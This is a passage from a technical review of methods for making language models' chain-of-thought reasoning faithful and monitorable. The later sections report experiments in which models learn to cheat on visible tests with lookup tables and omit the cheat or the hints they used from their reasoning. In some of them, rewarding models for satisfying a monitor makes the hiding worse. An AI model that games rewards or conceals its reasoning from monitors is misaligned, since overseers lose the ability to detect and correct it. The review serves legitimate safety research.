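|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 63.2 | 66.6 | 35.0 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 43.9 | 45.4 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 83.9 | 84.7 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 32.9 | 33.6 | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 26.9 | 27.3 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 39.6 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 50.0 |

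Every number goes up, but only the first gain in faithfulness is clearly larger than the reported error. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the gain is 0.7 points, with a standard error of 5.0 after training.

The measure also looks doubtful. Mistral scores as more faithful than Qwen on every test while being less accurate, and its highest faithfulness score is on StrategyQA, where it gets only 27% of yes-or-no questions right, which is worse than guessing. A separate model decides whether two answers match, and it may be rejecting answers that mean the same thing, which could explain the low accuracy. If so, it would also report changes of answer that never happened. The answers were also random samples, and the test as described has no control run in which the model continues from an unaltered step, so an answer that would have changed anyway counts as evidence that the step mattered.

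The accuracy gains have a similar problem. Swaroop and colleagues measured them against a model that had not been fine-tuned, and almost any fine-tuning on such problems might help. They took the gains as a by-product of faithfulness, since the two halves of each pair share an answer and the training never rewards accuracy directly. The LIFT version has a better comparison, a model fine-tuned for accuracy alone. With Mistral on GSM8K, LIFT scored 41% and that model scored 50%.

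There is also some doubt about what FRIT's pairs teach. The probability of the rejected text has two parts:

$$\log p(\tilde{C}, A \mid P) = \log p(\tilde{C} \mid P) + \log p(A \mid P, \tilde{C}).$$

Training can reduce the total by lowering either part. The aim is to make the answer depend more on the altered step, which happens when training lowers the second part. Lowering the first only makes the model even less likely to write irrelevant facts, which it already seldom did.

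Irrelevant facts are also unusually easy to notice. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, told four large reasoning models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step into a chain and asked them to find it. On a multiple-choice exam, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, compared with low single digits for a deleted or paraphrased step. In a related test, where the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the rest, the models did worse than chance at detecting any change. So a model could learn to react to sentences that look out of place without becoming more sensitive to a plausible wrong step. FRIT's models are much smaller than the ones tested here, and nobody seems to have checked whether this happened to them.

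### Rewarding the change directly

Two other methods put the model's sensitivity straight into the objective. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, use a small editor model that changes a single operator or a similar element, such as a minus sign to a plus. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(A^{+} \mid P, C) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P, \tilde{C})\big).$$

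The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities move when the operator changes. The minus sign means that training increases this difference, and λ sets how strongly. In the reported results for Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, altering the reasoning chain changed the answer on 22.4% of correctly answered questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.1% after fine-tuning with this objective, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. For kinds of alteration absent from training, the share was between 64% and 76%, so the model had learned more than a reaction to particular symbols.

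In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Lanham's planted mistakes to compute a reward for reinforcement learning. They trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO on logic and number puzzles. A frozen copy of the model wrote a wrong conclusion at each of five points in a chain of reasoning, and the model in training continued from each one. Responses with correct answers earned an extra reward equal to the share of these wrong conclusions that changed the answer.

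### What the methods take from outside

| Method | Source of the altered reasoning | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|
| FRODO | A larger language model | Correct chains and correct answers |
| FRIT | A corpus of facts and a model that rewrites them | A model that compares answers |
| LIFT | A corpus of facts and a model that rewrites them | Correct answers |
| Operator swaps | A trained editor model | Correct answers and a verifier of reasoning |
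| Planted-mistake reward | A frozen copy of the model | An answer checker |

Only the operator-swap method has an explicit external verifier. Its sensitivity term applies when a program accepts the original chain as valid and rejects the altered one. The method works fairly well even with a poor verifier. When about 61% of the verifier's judgements on GSM8K were sound, 71.8% of answers still changed.

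FRODO depends on outside judgement nearly as much as methods that use a judge model. GPT-3 supplies examples of good and bad reasoning for the small model to imitate or avoid, although no one scores the chains that the small model writes. The planted-mistake reward and LIFT depend on outside judgement less, about as much as methods that check answers. FRIT needs even less, because it checks only whether the model returns to its own first answer, right or wrong. The FRIT paper calls the method "supervision-free", which is fair as long as the corpus and the helper models don't count as supervision.

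### Obeying an error or correcting it

A necessity score rewards a model for carrying a planted error into its answer. It counts correcting the error in writing and silently ignoring it as equal failures, although Jia and Mu tried to separate the two. Counting the written correction as a failure is a mistake. If a model writes "wait, 4 × 6 is 24" and then answers 15, its answer follows from its chain, once the chain includes the correction.

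An example that Akter and colleagues offer as a success also shows the problem. The original chain contains 20 − 8 = 12, and the altered one contains 20 + 8 = 12. Given the altered chain, an ordinary model still answers 12, while theirs answers 28, which they take as proof that it depends on the chain. It does, but changing one symbol also made it give a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly.

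The same confusion affects comparisons between models. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered steps for GSM8K problems, it often judged them incorrect and wrote correct ones. The measured effect of the chain on the answer was therefore much smaller for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT, at 21 points against 56. Part of this difference arose because GPT-4 was better at catching mistakes, so the scores alone don't show that ChatGPT, the weaker model, is more faithful.

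Yu, Chen and colleagues found that training on such a score discouraged self-correction, as might be expected. They treated words like "wait" or "actually" as a sign of this. Such words appeared in 18% of chains after training on correct answers alone, and in 12% after training with the planted-mistake reward. On a puzzle that involves trying out combinations of numbers, 80% of steps tried a calculation after the first kind of training and 31% after the second. Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles did not suffer, at 43.0% against 41.8%, so losing these habits was not obviously harmful there. Rewards based on cutting the chain short did more damage. With CIR, the truncation score from the previous section, chains shrank from an average of 1,890 tokens to 316, and only 30% of them explicitly derived the answer.

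A model's tendency to follow whatever is in its reasoning chain may matter more outside puzzles. Jia and Mu point out that models increasingly continue from text they did not write, such as a tool's output or another model's reasoning. Such text can more easily mislead a model that has learned to follow its chain.

Some researchers train for the opposite behaviour, which is recovering from a flawed step. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B a flawed first step and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. The trained model solved 24% of problems that began with a flawed step, compared with 19% for a model trained without flawed steps, and both solved 41% of normal problems. With 100 problems in each test, a gap of five points could easily be chance. The researchers took the idea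 from RECAP, which trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning, making them harder to trick into harmful answers.

Training a model to recover from an error inserted into its reasoning rewards it equally for correcting the error in writing and for silently ignoring the error and answering directly from the question. This training could therefore strengthen the model's tendency to answer without using its written reasoning.

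A better objective would reward open correction and penalise silent correction. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that plants counterfactual reasoning in chains, makes a similar distinction by checking whether the model's stance stays continuous from the planted text to the answer. It finds that models maintain this continuity more easily on argumentative questions, where several conclusions are defensible, than on questions with one right answer.

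Using the distinction between open and silent correction in training is harder because someone has to read the continuation. Two people who labelled 500 of Jia and Mu's continuations agreed every time on whether the model had carried the error into its answer. The study's judge model matched their verdict on that question 96% of the time, but only 76% of the time when it also had to separate open from silent correction. In most of the disagreements, the judge marked a correction where the people had marked none. A program can reliably check whether the error reached the answer, but separating open from silent correction needs an external verifier that isn't very good yet.

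Altering the correction too might remove the need for the judge. If the model writes "wait, 4 × 6 is 24" and its answer changes when that line changes, the answer depended on the correction. None of the methods above rewards that dependence.

### Cues that the chain leaves out

Even a perfect version of this training would not teach a model to disclose the cues that influence its answers. Both terms in LIFT's score use the same prompt, so any cue in it is present before and after a reasoning step is altered. If the cue influences the answer directly, the answer stays likely after the step changes, and the low score shows that the answer didn't depend on that step. If the cue works by changing the argument, as in Chua and Evans's question about the temple mounds, the chain can score high and pass without mentioning the cue.

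The same gap is easier to see in FRODO. Its answering model may follow the chain exactly, but a separate model wrote the chain, and none of the three losses addresses why that model wrote what it did.

The training may even favour hidden use of a cue over open, direct use, since a model can raise its score by writing an argument that leads to the answer it was going to give anyway. In one example, Yu, Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips and planted a false answer, 0.24609375, in what looked like data attached to the question. The model trained with planted mistakes wrote 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 = 0.24609375. The correct product is 0.234375. The model used the planted answer as the result of its calculation, and a reader would take the error for an arithmetic mistake.

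Across 27 sets of puzzles, a judge model checked whether the chain acknowledged a false hint in cases where the hint had changed a right answer to the hinted one. The acknowledgment rate was 20.2% for the original model, 18.8% after training on correct answers alone, and 16.1% with the planted-mistake reward. These differences are small, and there is no sign that the planted-mistake reward made the model more likely to acknowledge the hint.

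The paper's own method, CRoS, did better. It shuffles the reasoning steps without changing their content, and rewards chains whose answer becomes less likely after the shuffle. The acknowledgement rate rose to 34.0%, and accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles to 46.8%. Under a stricter count that required the chain to name the source of the hint, the rate was 26.0%, compared with 12.1% for the original model. The reason for the improvement is unclear. The frozen original model computes the probabilities, so the reward measures how much that model depends on the order of the steps, and the model in training may depend on it differently.

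CRoS also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score for going along with hints rose from 0.106 to 0.218. If that score is the share of questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, multiplying it by the share of unacknowledged cases shows roughly how often the model followed a hint without acknowledging it: about 8% of questions before CRoS and 14% after. The model acknowledged the hint in a larger fraction of the answers it influenced, but the number of influenced answers grew enough that unacknowledged cases also increased.

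## Blocking the direct route from question to answer

The methods in the last section trained the model to respond to its chain but let it see the whole prompt while it answered. A more drastic approach is to block the direct route from question to answer, so that information can reach the answer only through the chain.

### Handing the chain to a solver

An early system of this kind involved no training. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prompted a language model to translate each question into a chain that mixes plain-English comments with code. A solver, such as a Python interpreter, ran the code, and its output was the answer. For example, if the question is how many cars are in a car park after 2 join the 3 already there, the model writes comments that split the problem into smaller questions, with a line of Python for each, and the interpreter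 returns 5.

The interpreter never sees the question, so the answer must depend on the code. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the system solved 72.3% of GSM8K's word problems, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary chain of thought. The solver accounted for much of this accuracy, which fell by 50.8 points when Codex had to work out the result of its own code. On StrategyQA, the system scored 63.0%, below the ordinary chain's 72.5%. Many of those questions are difficult because they require facts that a solver cannot supply. Codex also often made syntax errors in Datalog, the logic language it had to use.

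The guarantee is narrower than the system's name suggests, because only the code determines the answer and nothing forces the comments to match it. The code can also contain false claims and still produce the right answer. For a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great, one correct chain listed Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan. An ordinary language model writes the code, and Lyu and colleagues describe this step as "still opaque". In the triangle problem, a model influenced by the false hint could write a program that prints 32, and the interpreter would run it.

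Later solver systems have the same weak point. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic problems into a symbolic language, claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logical constraints to cope with translation errors. Many questions also have no natural translation into code. The methods below keep the chain in ordinary language and have the model itself read it.

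### Answering from the chain alone

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), a model reads the prompt and writes a chain of thought of limited length. The training program then deletes the prompt, and the same model predicts the answer from the chain. "Markovian" refers to Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

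With the prompt gone, I(P;A|C) is zero by construction, so the chain is always complete. Training has to make it sufficient. The reward, which the team calls informativeness, is

$$R = \ln p_\theta(A^+ \mid C) - \ln p_0(A^+ \mid C_0).$$

Here p_θ is the model in training, A⁺ is the correct answer, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and C₀ is the frozen copy's chain for the same question. In an invented example, suppose the model in training gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after its chain, and the frozen copy gives it 0.2 after C₀. The reward is then ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

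Each training step takes one question, samples several chains from the model and one from the frozen copy, and computes R for each of the model's chains. As in GRPO, it then measures each reward relative to the others. Since the same weights write the chain and predict the answer, the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(C \mid P) + \nabla \ln p_\theta(A^+ \mid C)\,\big].$$

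The first part makes high-reward chains more probable. The second makes the model better at predicting the correct answer from the chain it has written. A separate penalty discourages chains to which the frozen copy assigns low probability.

The frozen copy influences training only through the penalty. Its score in the reward has no effect on learning. All the chains in a batch answer the same question and share one baseline, so subtracting the batch average cancels the score exactly.

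The method needs correct answers, but it does not need anyone to judge the chains. In one experiment, the answers came from Wikipedia articles, so no labelling was needed. The model read the first 200 tokens of an article, wrote a chain of up to 50 tokens, and predicted the article's next 100 tokens from that chain.

The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for a model trained the same way, except that it could also see the question when it answered. ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions, and each sum has fifteen numbers.

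| Test | Before training (%) | Answers from the chain alone (%) | Also sees the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Sums | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 on MMLU. Some of the large gains over the untrained model may come from learning to get to the point, because the chains were limited to between 50 and 150 tokens. In a published example, the untrained model used all its tokens on general advice about addition and never reached a total, while the trained model added the fifteen numbers one at a time and got 761. The training did not always work. Qwen3-4B went from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but reached only 0.5% on the addition problems.

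Viteri and colleagues then damaged the chains by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off one end. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell 25 points more, on average, for the model that answered from the chain alone than for the model that also saw the question. The extra loss was 11.2 points on SVAMP and about 5 on GSM8K, and it was slightly negative on the sums. The team takes this as evidence that the answer relies more on the chain, which it does, but the comparison was hardly fair because the model that saw the question could fall back on it. A more informative test would be to give the question back to the model trained without it and check whether it still relied on its chain.

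### Can other models use the reasoning?

A model that answers from its own chain might develop a private code that a human reader cannot decode, and use it to hide the question or an answer in ordinary-looking text. Viteri and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages this, and they tested it by giving Llama's GSM8K chains to three other models: Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much older and weaker GPT-2. As training raised Llama's reward, the other three models also assigned higher probability to the correct answers. Mistral's Wikipedia chains likewise helped Llama.

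This is good evidence against an elaborate private code, since GPT-2 would be unlikely to decode one. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning, because the trained model's chain for the sum contains the words "The answer is 761", and a model can predict 761 after that without doing any arithmetic.

The Wikipedia task shows that a chain can be informative even when it is closer to copying than to reasoning. One passage about apoptosis, a form of cell death, broke off partway through the word "and", after "an". The trained model's chain mostly summarized the passage and broke off at the same two letters, which helps with predicting the next characters because they begin with "d".

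When the answer is short, the chain can simply state it within the length limit. Viteri and colleagues rely instead on hard problems to push the model to do its work in writing, which fits Jia and Mu's results. On easier questions the model could choose an answer first and write the reasons afterwards, and Viteri and colleagues do not claim full faithfulness.

### Changing only the update

A Markovian model has to answer without seeing the question, both during training and when it is used afterwards, or the guarantee disappears. Jia and colleagues looked for a way to train a model that would run normally after training. Their four methods differ from ordinary GRPO only in the update step, when the training program processes each response again and adjusts the model's weights.

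Two of them act on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. A score z_ij sets how much the token at position i takes from the token at position j, and a score of minus infinity means that it takes nothing. The *update mask* uses this to hide the prompt from the answer during the update:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for } i \in A,\ j \in P.$$

The model then learns from a calculation in which the answer tokens can draw on the chain but not directly on the prompt. A drawback is that this differs from the calculation that produced the response. The *gradient mask* avoids the mismatch:

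$$\tilde{z}_{ij} = \text{sg}(G_{ij}\, z_{ij}) + (1 - G_{ij})\, z_{ij}.$$

G_ij is 1 for the links from answer to prompt and 0 for all others. The stop-gradient operator sg leaves a number unchanged but prevents training from adjusting whatever produced it. The model can still use the answer's links to the prompt, but the update cannot reinforce them.

*CoT Gradient* works on token positions instead of links. In each linear layer of the network, which multiplies its input by a table of weights W, the output at position t becomes

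$$y_t = m_t\, x_t W + (1 - m_t)\, x_t\, \text{sg}(W) + b,$$

where x_t is the layer's input, b is a constant, and m_t is 1 for tokens in the chain and 0 elsewhere. The output is the same as before, but only the chain's positions contribute to changes in W. A right answer can still improve the chain, because the answer draws on the model's internal states at those positions. The same weights also process the prompt and the answer, so the model's handling of both can change, but only as a side effect.

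*FACT* (faithfulness-adversarial CoT training) makes the prompt less reliable. It calculates a small disturbance to the model's internal representation of the prompt, in whichever direction would raise the loss most:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}).$$

It then adds the disturbance, whose size is set by ε, and trains on the result. The idea resembles the arithmetic experiments of Wang, Alazali and Zhong, whose small models kept working step by step when the prompt was noisier than the reasoning chain.

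The overheads below are for a sequence of s tokens, p of them in the prompt, and a model with L layers of width d and n attention heads per layer. FACT adds its disturbance at layer ℓ.

| Method | Extra computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | s²nL | s²nL |
| Gradient mask | s²nL | s²nL |
| CoT Gradient | sd²L | sdL |
| FACT | (L − ℓ)sd² | pd |

The computing resources needed for the two masks grow with the square of the sequence length. The longest sequences in the team's third experiment were about eleven times as long as those in the first, so the masks would have needed more than a hundred times the resources per sequence. The masks are also incompatible with FlashAttention, the usual fast way of computing attention. Jia and colleagues therefore left both masks out of the third experiment.

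### Three experiments

The first experiment gave Gemma3-1B multiplication and division problems with a hint, "A Stanford professor guessed", followed by a number. The number was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy by repeating it. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong hints, while its chains seldom contained the hinted number. All four methods made the number appear in the chains much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong, so it seems to have both exposed the model's reliance on the hint and reduced it.

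The fact that a number appears is weak evidence that the model is disclosing the hint, though. When the hint is right, correct working contains the same number, so the rate could rise just because the model writes out more of the arithmetic.

A second measurement is more convincing. Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the chain, by flipping its sign, doubling it or picking another at random, and recorded how far each change moved the answer probabilities. They compared the two effects with

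$$\frac{|\text{KL}_C| - |\text{KL}_P|}{|\text{KL}_C| + |\text{KL}_P|},$$

which is positive when changing the chain matters more and negative when changing the prompt does. Under ordinary GRPO it became more negative as training went on. With CoT Gradient and the two masks it stayed near zero or above. FACT improved on ordinary training less consistently.

In the second experiment, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs. It could see some of the tests and was rewarded for passing those. It could therefore cheat by writing a lookup table that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. One published prompt told the model not to do this, but every version of the model learned to do it anyway. Nearly all their programs passed the visible tests, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%.

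The lookup table almost never appeared in the chain after ordinary GRPO or with the gradient mask. It appeared much more often with the update mask, FACT and CoT Gradient, and CoT Gradient gave the most consistent results. The gradient mask may fail because it leaves the direct route open. It stops training from strengthening the links between answer and prompt, but a model that can already copy test cases from the prompt hardly needs stronger links. The same pattern held for a model with 12 billion parameters.

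A chain can contain a cheat without labeling it as one. One published chain describes the faulty program as misreading the dimensions, then presents a lookup table as the corrected version. Readers will miss the cheat if they read only the English and not the code. Jia and colleagues also had a language model, which took no part in training, judge whether each chain revealed the shortcut. With CoT Gradient, it judged that nearly all the chains behind cheating programs did.

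The third experiment is the most relevant to whether these results generalise. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and compared CoT Gradient with ordinary GRPO. It then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. Among the answers that followed a hint, verbalization declined during GRPO training but not under CoT Gradient.

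Jia and colleagues report two rates of verbalization. The implicit rate levelled off at around 0.9 with CoT Gradient. If "implicit" means that the hinted number appears in the chain, as it did in the arithmetic experiment, a chain could count just by arriving at the hinted answer, even if it contains nothing about where that answer came from. The explicit rate, which is the better sign of disclosure, stayed stable with CoT Gradient and fell with ordinary GRPO.

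This result compares well with that of CRoS, the step-shuffling reward from the last section, which made a model acknowledge hints more often but also follow more of them. CoT Gradient kept acknowledgement from declining without making the model follow more hints. The team's more general measures of how the answer depends on the prompt and the chain moved in the same direction, though their reliability is a separate question.

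All four methods need only the answer checker that GRPO already uses. No person, judge model, simulator or probe evaluates the reasoning during training, so CoT Gradient is one of the clearest cases of better disclosure without an external verifier. Jia and colleagues caution that the methods mainly make shortcuts easier to see, and that a model can still cheat or follow a bad hint. They have also tested only fairly small models and obvious shortcuts, such as a stated hint or a table of test cases.

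### Hiding the question while the model answers

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combine special training with a mask that stays on when the model is in use. They define faithfulness as completeness in its strictest form:

$$p(A \mid P, C) = p(A \mid C).$$

They considered training the model from the start to answer from the chain alone, but expected two problems. A question usually has one right answer and many valid chains, so the easiest way to make the chain determine the answer is to state the answer in it. Chains in ordinary language also depend on the question. A chain for a true-or-false question, for instance, may establish all the relevant facts without repeating the statement to be judged.

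The training therefore lets the model see the question in most examples. It uses five losses, added together:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = &-\log p(C \mid P) - \log p(A^+ \mid P, C) - \log p(A^- \mid P, C^-)\\ &- \log p(A^+ \mid P', C) - \log p(A^+ \mid \varnothing, C).\end{aligned}$$

The first two losses are ordinary training on a correct chain and its answer. The third is the same as FRODO's counterfactual loss. In the fourth, P′ is the prompt with a false cue about what an MIT professor believes, and the model must still give the answer the chain supports. The fifth omits the question. Only the first loss affects how the model writes chains, so the model never learns to produce the counterfactual ones.

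When the trained model answers a question, the mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the question, much as Jia and colleagues' update mask does during training. The options in a multiple-choice question stay visible. For true-or-false questions, the mask hides only 80% of the question's tokens so that the model can still identify what it has to judge.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions. They combined the results of four tests into one score between 0 and 1. The tests replaced the chain with dots, cut it short, swapped it for one with a different answer, and changed the question while keeping the chain. CASE scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and question set, beating the best competing method in each by an average of 37%. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, practically the same as the best competitors'. One competitor, FRODO, lowered Qwen3-8B's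 combined score on ARC-Challenge from 0.332 to 0.188.

Almost all of CASE's improvement came from the mask, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge show:

| Version | Combined score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.297 | 86.2 |
| Training only | 0.320 | 88.8 |
| Mask only | 0.630 | 84.4 |
| Training and mask | 0.650 | 86.8 |
| Training, with the question deleted | 0.444 | 85.6 |

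The mask requires no training, and to some extent it guarantees a high score, because if the answer cannot draw on the question, replacing the chain with dots leaves the model with little more than the options. Training had some effect by itself. Changing the question while keeping the chain changed 32.4% of the original model's answers and 18.8% of the trained model's. But the trained model did not depend much more on its chain in the other tests, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that training could replace the mask.

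CASE also relies on more outside help than the update-time methods do. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote both the correct and the counterfactual chains, and the team kept a correct chain only if its answer matched the known one. None of the four tests measures whether a chain mentions a cue, so it is unknown whether CASE improves disclosure of cues.

Deleting the question (last row of the table) closes the direct route more thoroughly than a mask, yet the model scored as less faithful. On the test that changes the question and keeps the chain, 18% of answers changed, even though the model was answering without the question. That suggests the test picks up something besides the influence of the question.

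A mask can still leave a direct route open. It stops the answer from attending to the question's tokens, but the answer can attend to the internal states the transformer computes for each token of the chain. Those states can carry information from the prompt that is missing from the words. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and count such information as part of the chain. A human reader sees only the words, however, so for oversight this is still a direct route from question to answer. Jia and colleagues' update mask has the same gap.

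Their results on StrategyQA suggest that the gap matters. With the question entirely masked, changing it while keeping the words of the chain changed Llama's answer 65% of the time, up from 22.6% with no mask. They attribute the rise to the model's difficulty in choosing correctly between true and false when it sees so little of the question. But if every answer was either true or false, two answers drawn at random from the same distribution would differ at most half the time. In that case, the question must still have been influencing the answers, and the states behind the chain are the obvious path. Markovian training avoids this problem by deleting the prompt and recomputing those states from the words of the chain.

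## Rewarding reasoning that predicts the model's own output

CoT Gradient and the related methods still need an answer checker. Another kind of reward needs neither a checker nor a reference answer. It favours reasoning that predicts what the model writes next, right or wrong, and can be computed from the model's own probabilities alone. This is about as close as training can get to using no verifier.

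The quantity to maximise is

$$I(A; C \mid P) = H(A \mid P) - H(A \mid P, C),$$

which is how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt. It is easy to confuse with I(P;A|C), the measure of completeness, which should be close to zero.

### Scoring an output under other chains

Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and three colleagues developed a way to estimate this quantity in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt. The training program takes each output and computes its probability after its own chain, then after every chain in the group:

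$$\hat{I}_i = \log p(A_i \mid P, C_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(A_i \mid P, C_k).$$

Suppose the model samples three chains for a question with a one-word answer, and answers "yes" after the first. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after that chain and 0.1 after each of the other two. The mean is 0.33, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.33) = ln 2.4, or about 0.88. If the probability is 0.8 after all three chains, the mean is also 0.8 and the reward is ln 1 = 0. The first chain may look just as sensible in both cases, but in the second it makes "yes" no more likely than the other chains do.

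Replacing a chain of thought with another tests whether the original is necessary for the model's output, much as inserting a mistake does. The model supplies the replacements itself, so this method requires no editor model or corpus of facts.

The zero reward is also a weakness. If a model reliably solves a problem, all its chains lead to the same answer and the reward is zero, even if every answer depended on the written working. The reward therefore works only where a model's responses differ, as they nearly always do for long outputs such as programs.

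### Rewarding a reference answer instead

Other researchers use the model's probabilities to replace the answer checker. In VeriFree, the method of *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), the reward for a chain is the probability of a known correct answer, p(A⁺|P,C). A model learns nothing from this reward if the probability of that answer is near zero at the start. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the chain as a hidden variable that should make the correct answer more likely, which helps with answers that a program cannot easily mark, such as long proofs. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several versions of the reward, including the logarithm of the probability.

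These methods are "verifier-free" because they don't need a program to mark the model's answers, but the correct answers still come from outside. They also put less pressure on the chain to affect the answer. If "yes" is correct and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 after each of the three chains, VeriFree's reward is 0.8 for each, although none of them made a difference. Part of VeriFree's update also trains the model to give the reference answer after seeing both the prompt and the chain, which could strengthen the direct route from prompt to answer.

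It is unclear whether anyone has measured the faithfulness of chains trained this way. The closest evidence comes from a comparison model that Viteri and colleagues trained on a similar reward. This model could see the question as well as the chain when it answered, and on ARC-Challenge it depended less on an intact chain than the model that answered from the chain alone.

### What the theory guarantees

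The theory behind the information reward concerns a monitor that predicts some property of the output, Y, such as whether a program cheats. The uplift, δ, is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the chain, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. Anwar's team proved that

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; C \mid P)},$$

with information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the chain carries 0.02 nats about cheating, reading it can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The bound is loose. On a yes-or-no property the uplift can never exceed 50 points, so the formula rules nothing out once the chain carries more than 0.125 nats.

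A further result gives the minimum information a monitor needs from the chain to judge a yes-or-no property with a given accuracy. When yes and no are equally likely, the minimum is 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%.

Nobody can train on I(Y;C|P) without first choosing Y, and the appeal of monitoring is partly that it might catch problems nobody has anticipated. The team therefore trains on I(A;C|P), which splits in two:

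$$I(A; C \mid P) = I(Y; C \mid P) + I(A; C \mid P, Y).$$

The last term is the information the chain carries about the output apart from Y. Neither term can be negative, so a chain that carries no information about the output carries none about cheating. Positive information is therefore necessary for monitoring, but not sufficient. A chain that reveals only whether a program will use a loop or recursion, which is worth one bit if the two are equally likely, would earn a high reward but would not help the monitor detect cheating.

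The team also proved that if training only adds information to a chain of thought, an ideal monitor gets no worse at predicting any property and gets better at predicting at least one. However, that property may not be of interest, and real training can also remove information.

The more serious restriction for faithfulness is that Y must be a property of the output, judged with the prompt in view. Y can be whether a program contains a cheat, but not whether a professor's suggestion caused an answer, because a model can give the same answer to the same prompt for different reasons. If a model argued for the Hohokam in half its responses to the temple-mound question and for the Mississippians in the rest, its chains could carry a full bit of information about which answer it gives without mentioning the professor.

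### Adding the reward to task and monitor rewards

Anwar's team tested the reward on three tasks that the model could cheat on. In Python exercises, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earned the task reward by passing two visible tests, while a third test was hidden. In hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned the task reward if the translation compiled, even if it had no content. The team made the first two shortcuts easy to find by fine-tuning the model on examples of cheating code and by hinting in the mathematics prompt that negative answers earned a higher reward.

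A second Qwen model served as the monitor. In most runs, the model in training received a higher reward when the monitor judged its chain of thought honest. A baseline with true labels also rewarded the model whenever the monitor's verdict was correct. The table shows the results at the end of training.

| Rewards | Python: cheating (%) | Python: monitor correct (%) | Maths: cheating (%) | Maths: monitor correct (%) | Lean: cheating (%) | Lean: monitor correct (%) |
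|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 95.7 | 92.5 | 99.1 | 31.9 | 85.1 | 16.0 |
| Task, monitor | 72.0 | 28.5 | 96.9 | 6.4 | 98.4 | 0.8 |
| Task, monitor, information | 11.9 | 88.9 | 1.3 | 94.3 | 25.8 | 51.2 |
| Task, monitor, true labels | 5.5 | 94.4 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 6.3 | 80.8 |

On mathematics and Lean, the model's chains of thought hid its cheating even when the monitor had no effect on the reward. Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made the concealment worse on all three tasks. The information reward greatly reduced cheating, and on Python and mathematics it came close to the baseline that used true labels. However, the model trained with it genuinely solved fewer problems than the baseline did: 71% versus 79% in Python, 19% versus 26% in mathematics, and 23% versus 32% in Lean.

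The monitor was more accurate than under the task and monitor rewards mostly because the model cheated less. Only 11.9% of Python responses involved cheating, so a monitor that called every response honest would have been right 88.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the real monitor. Calling every response honest would have been more accurate than the real monitor on mathematics (98.7% against 94.3%) and Lean (74% against 51%).

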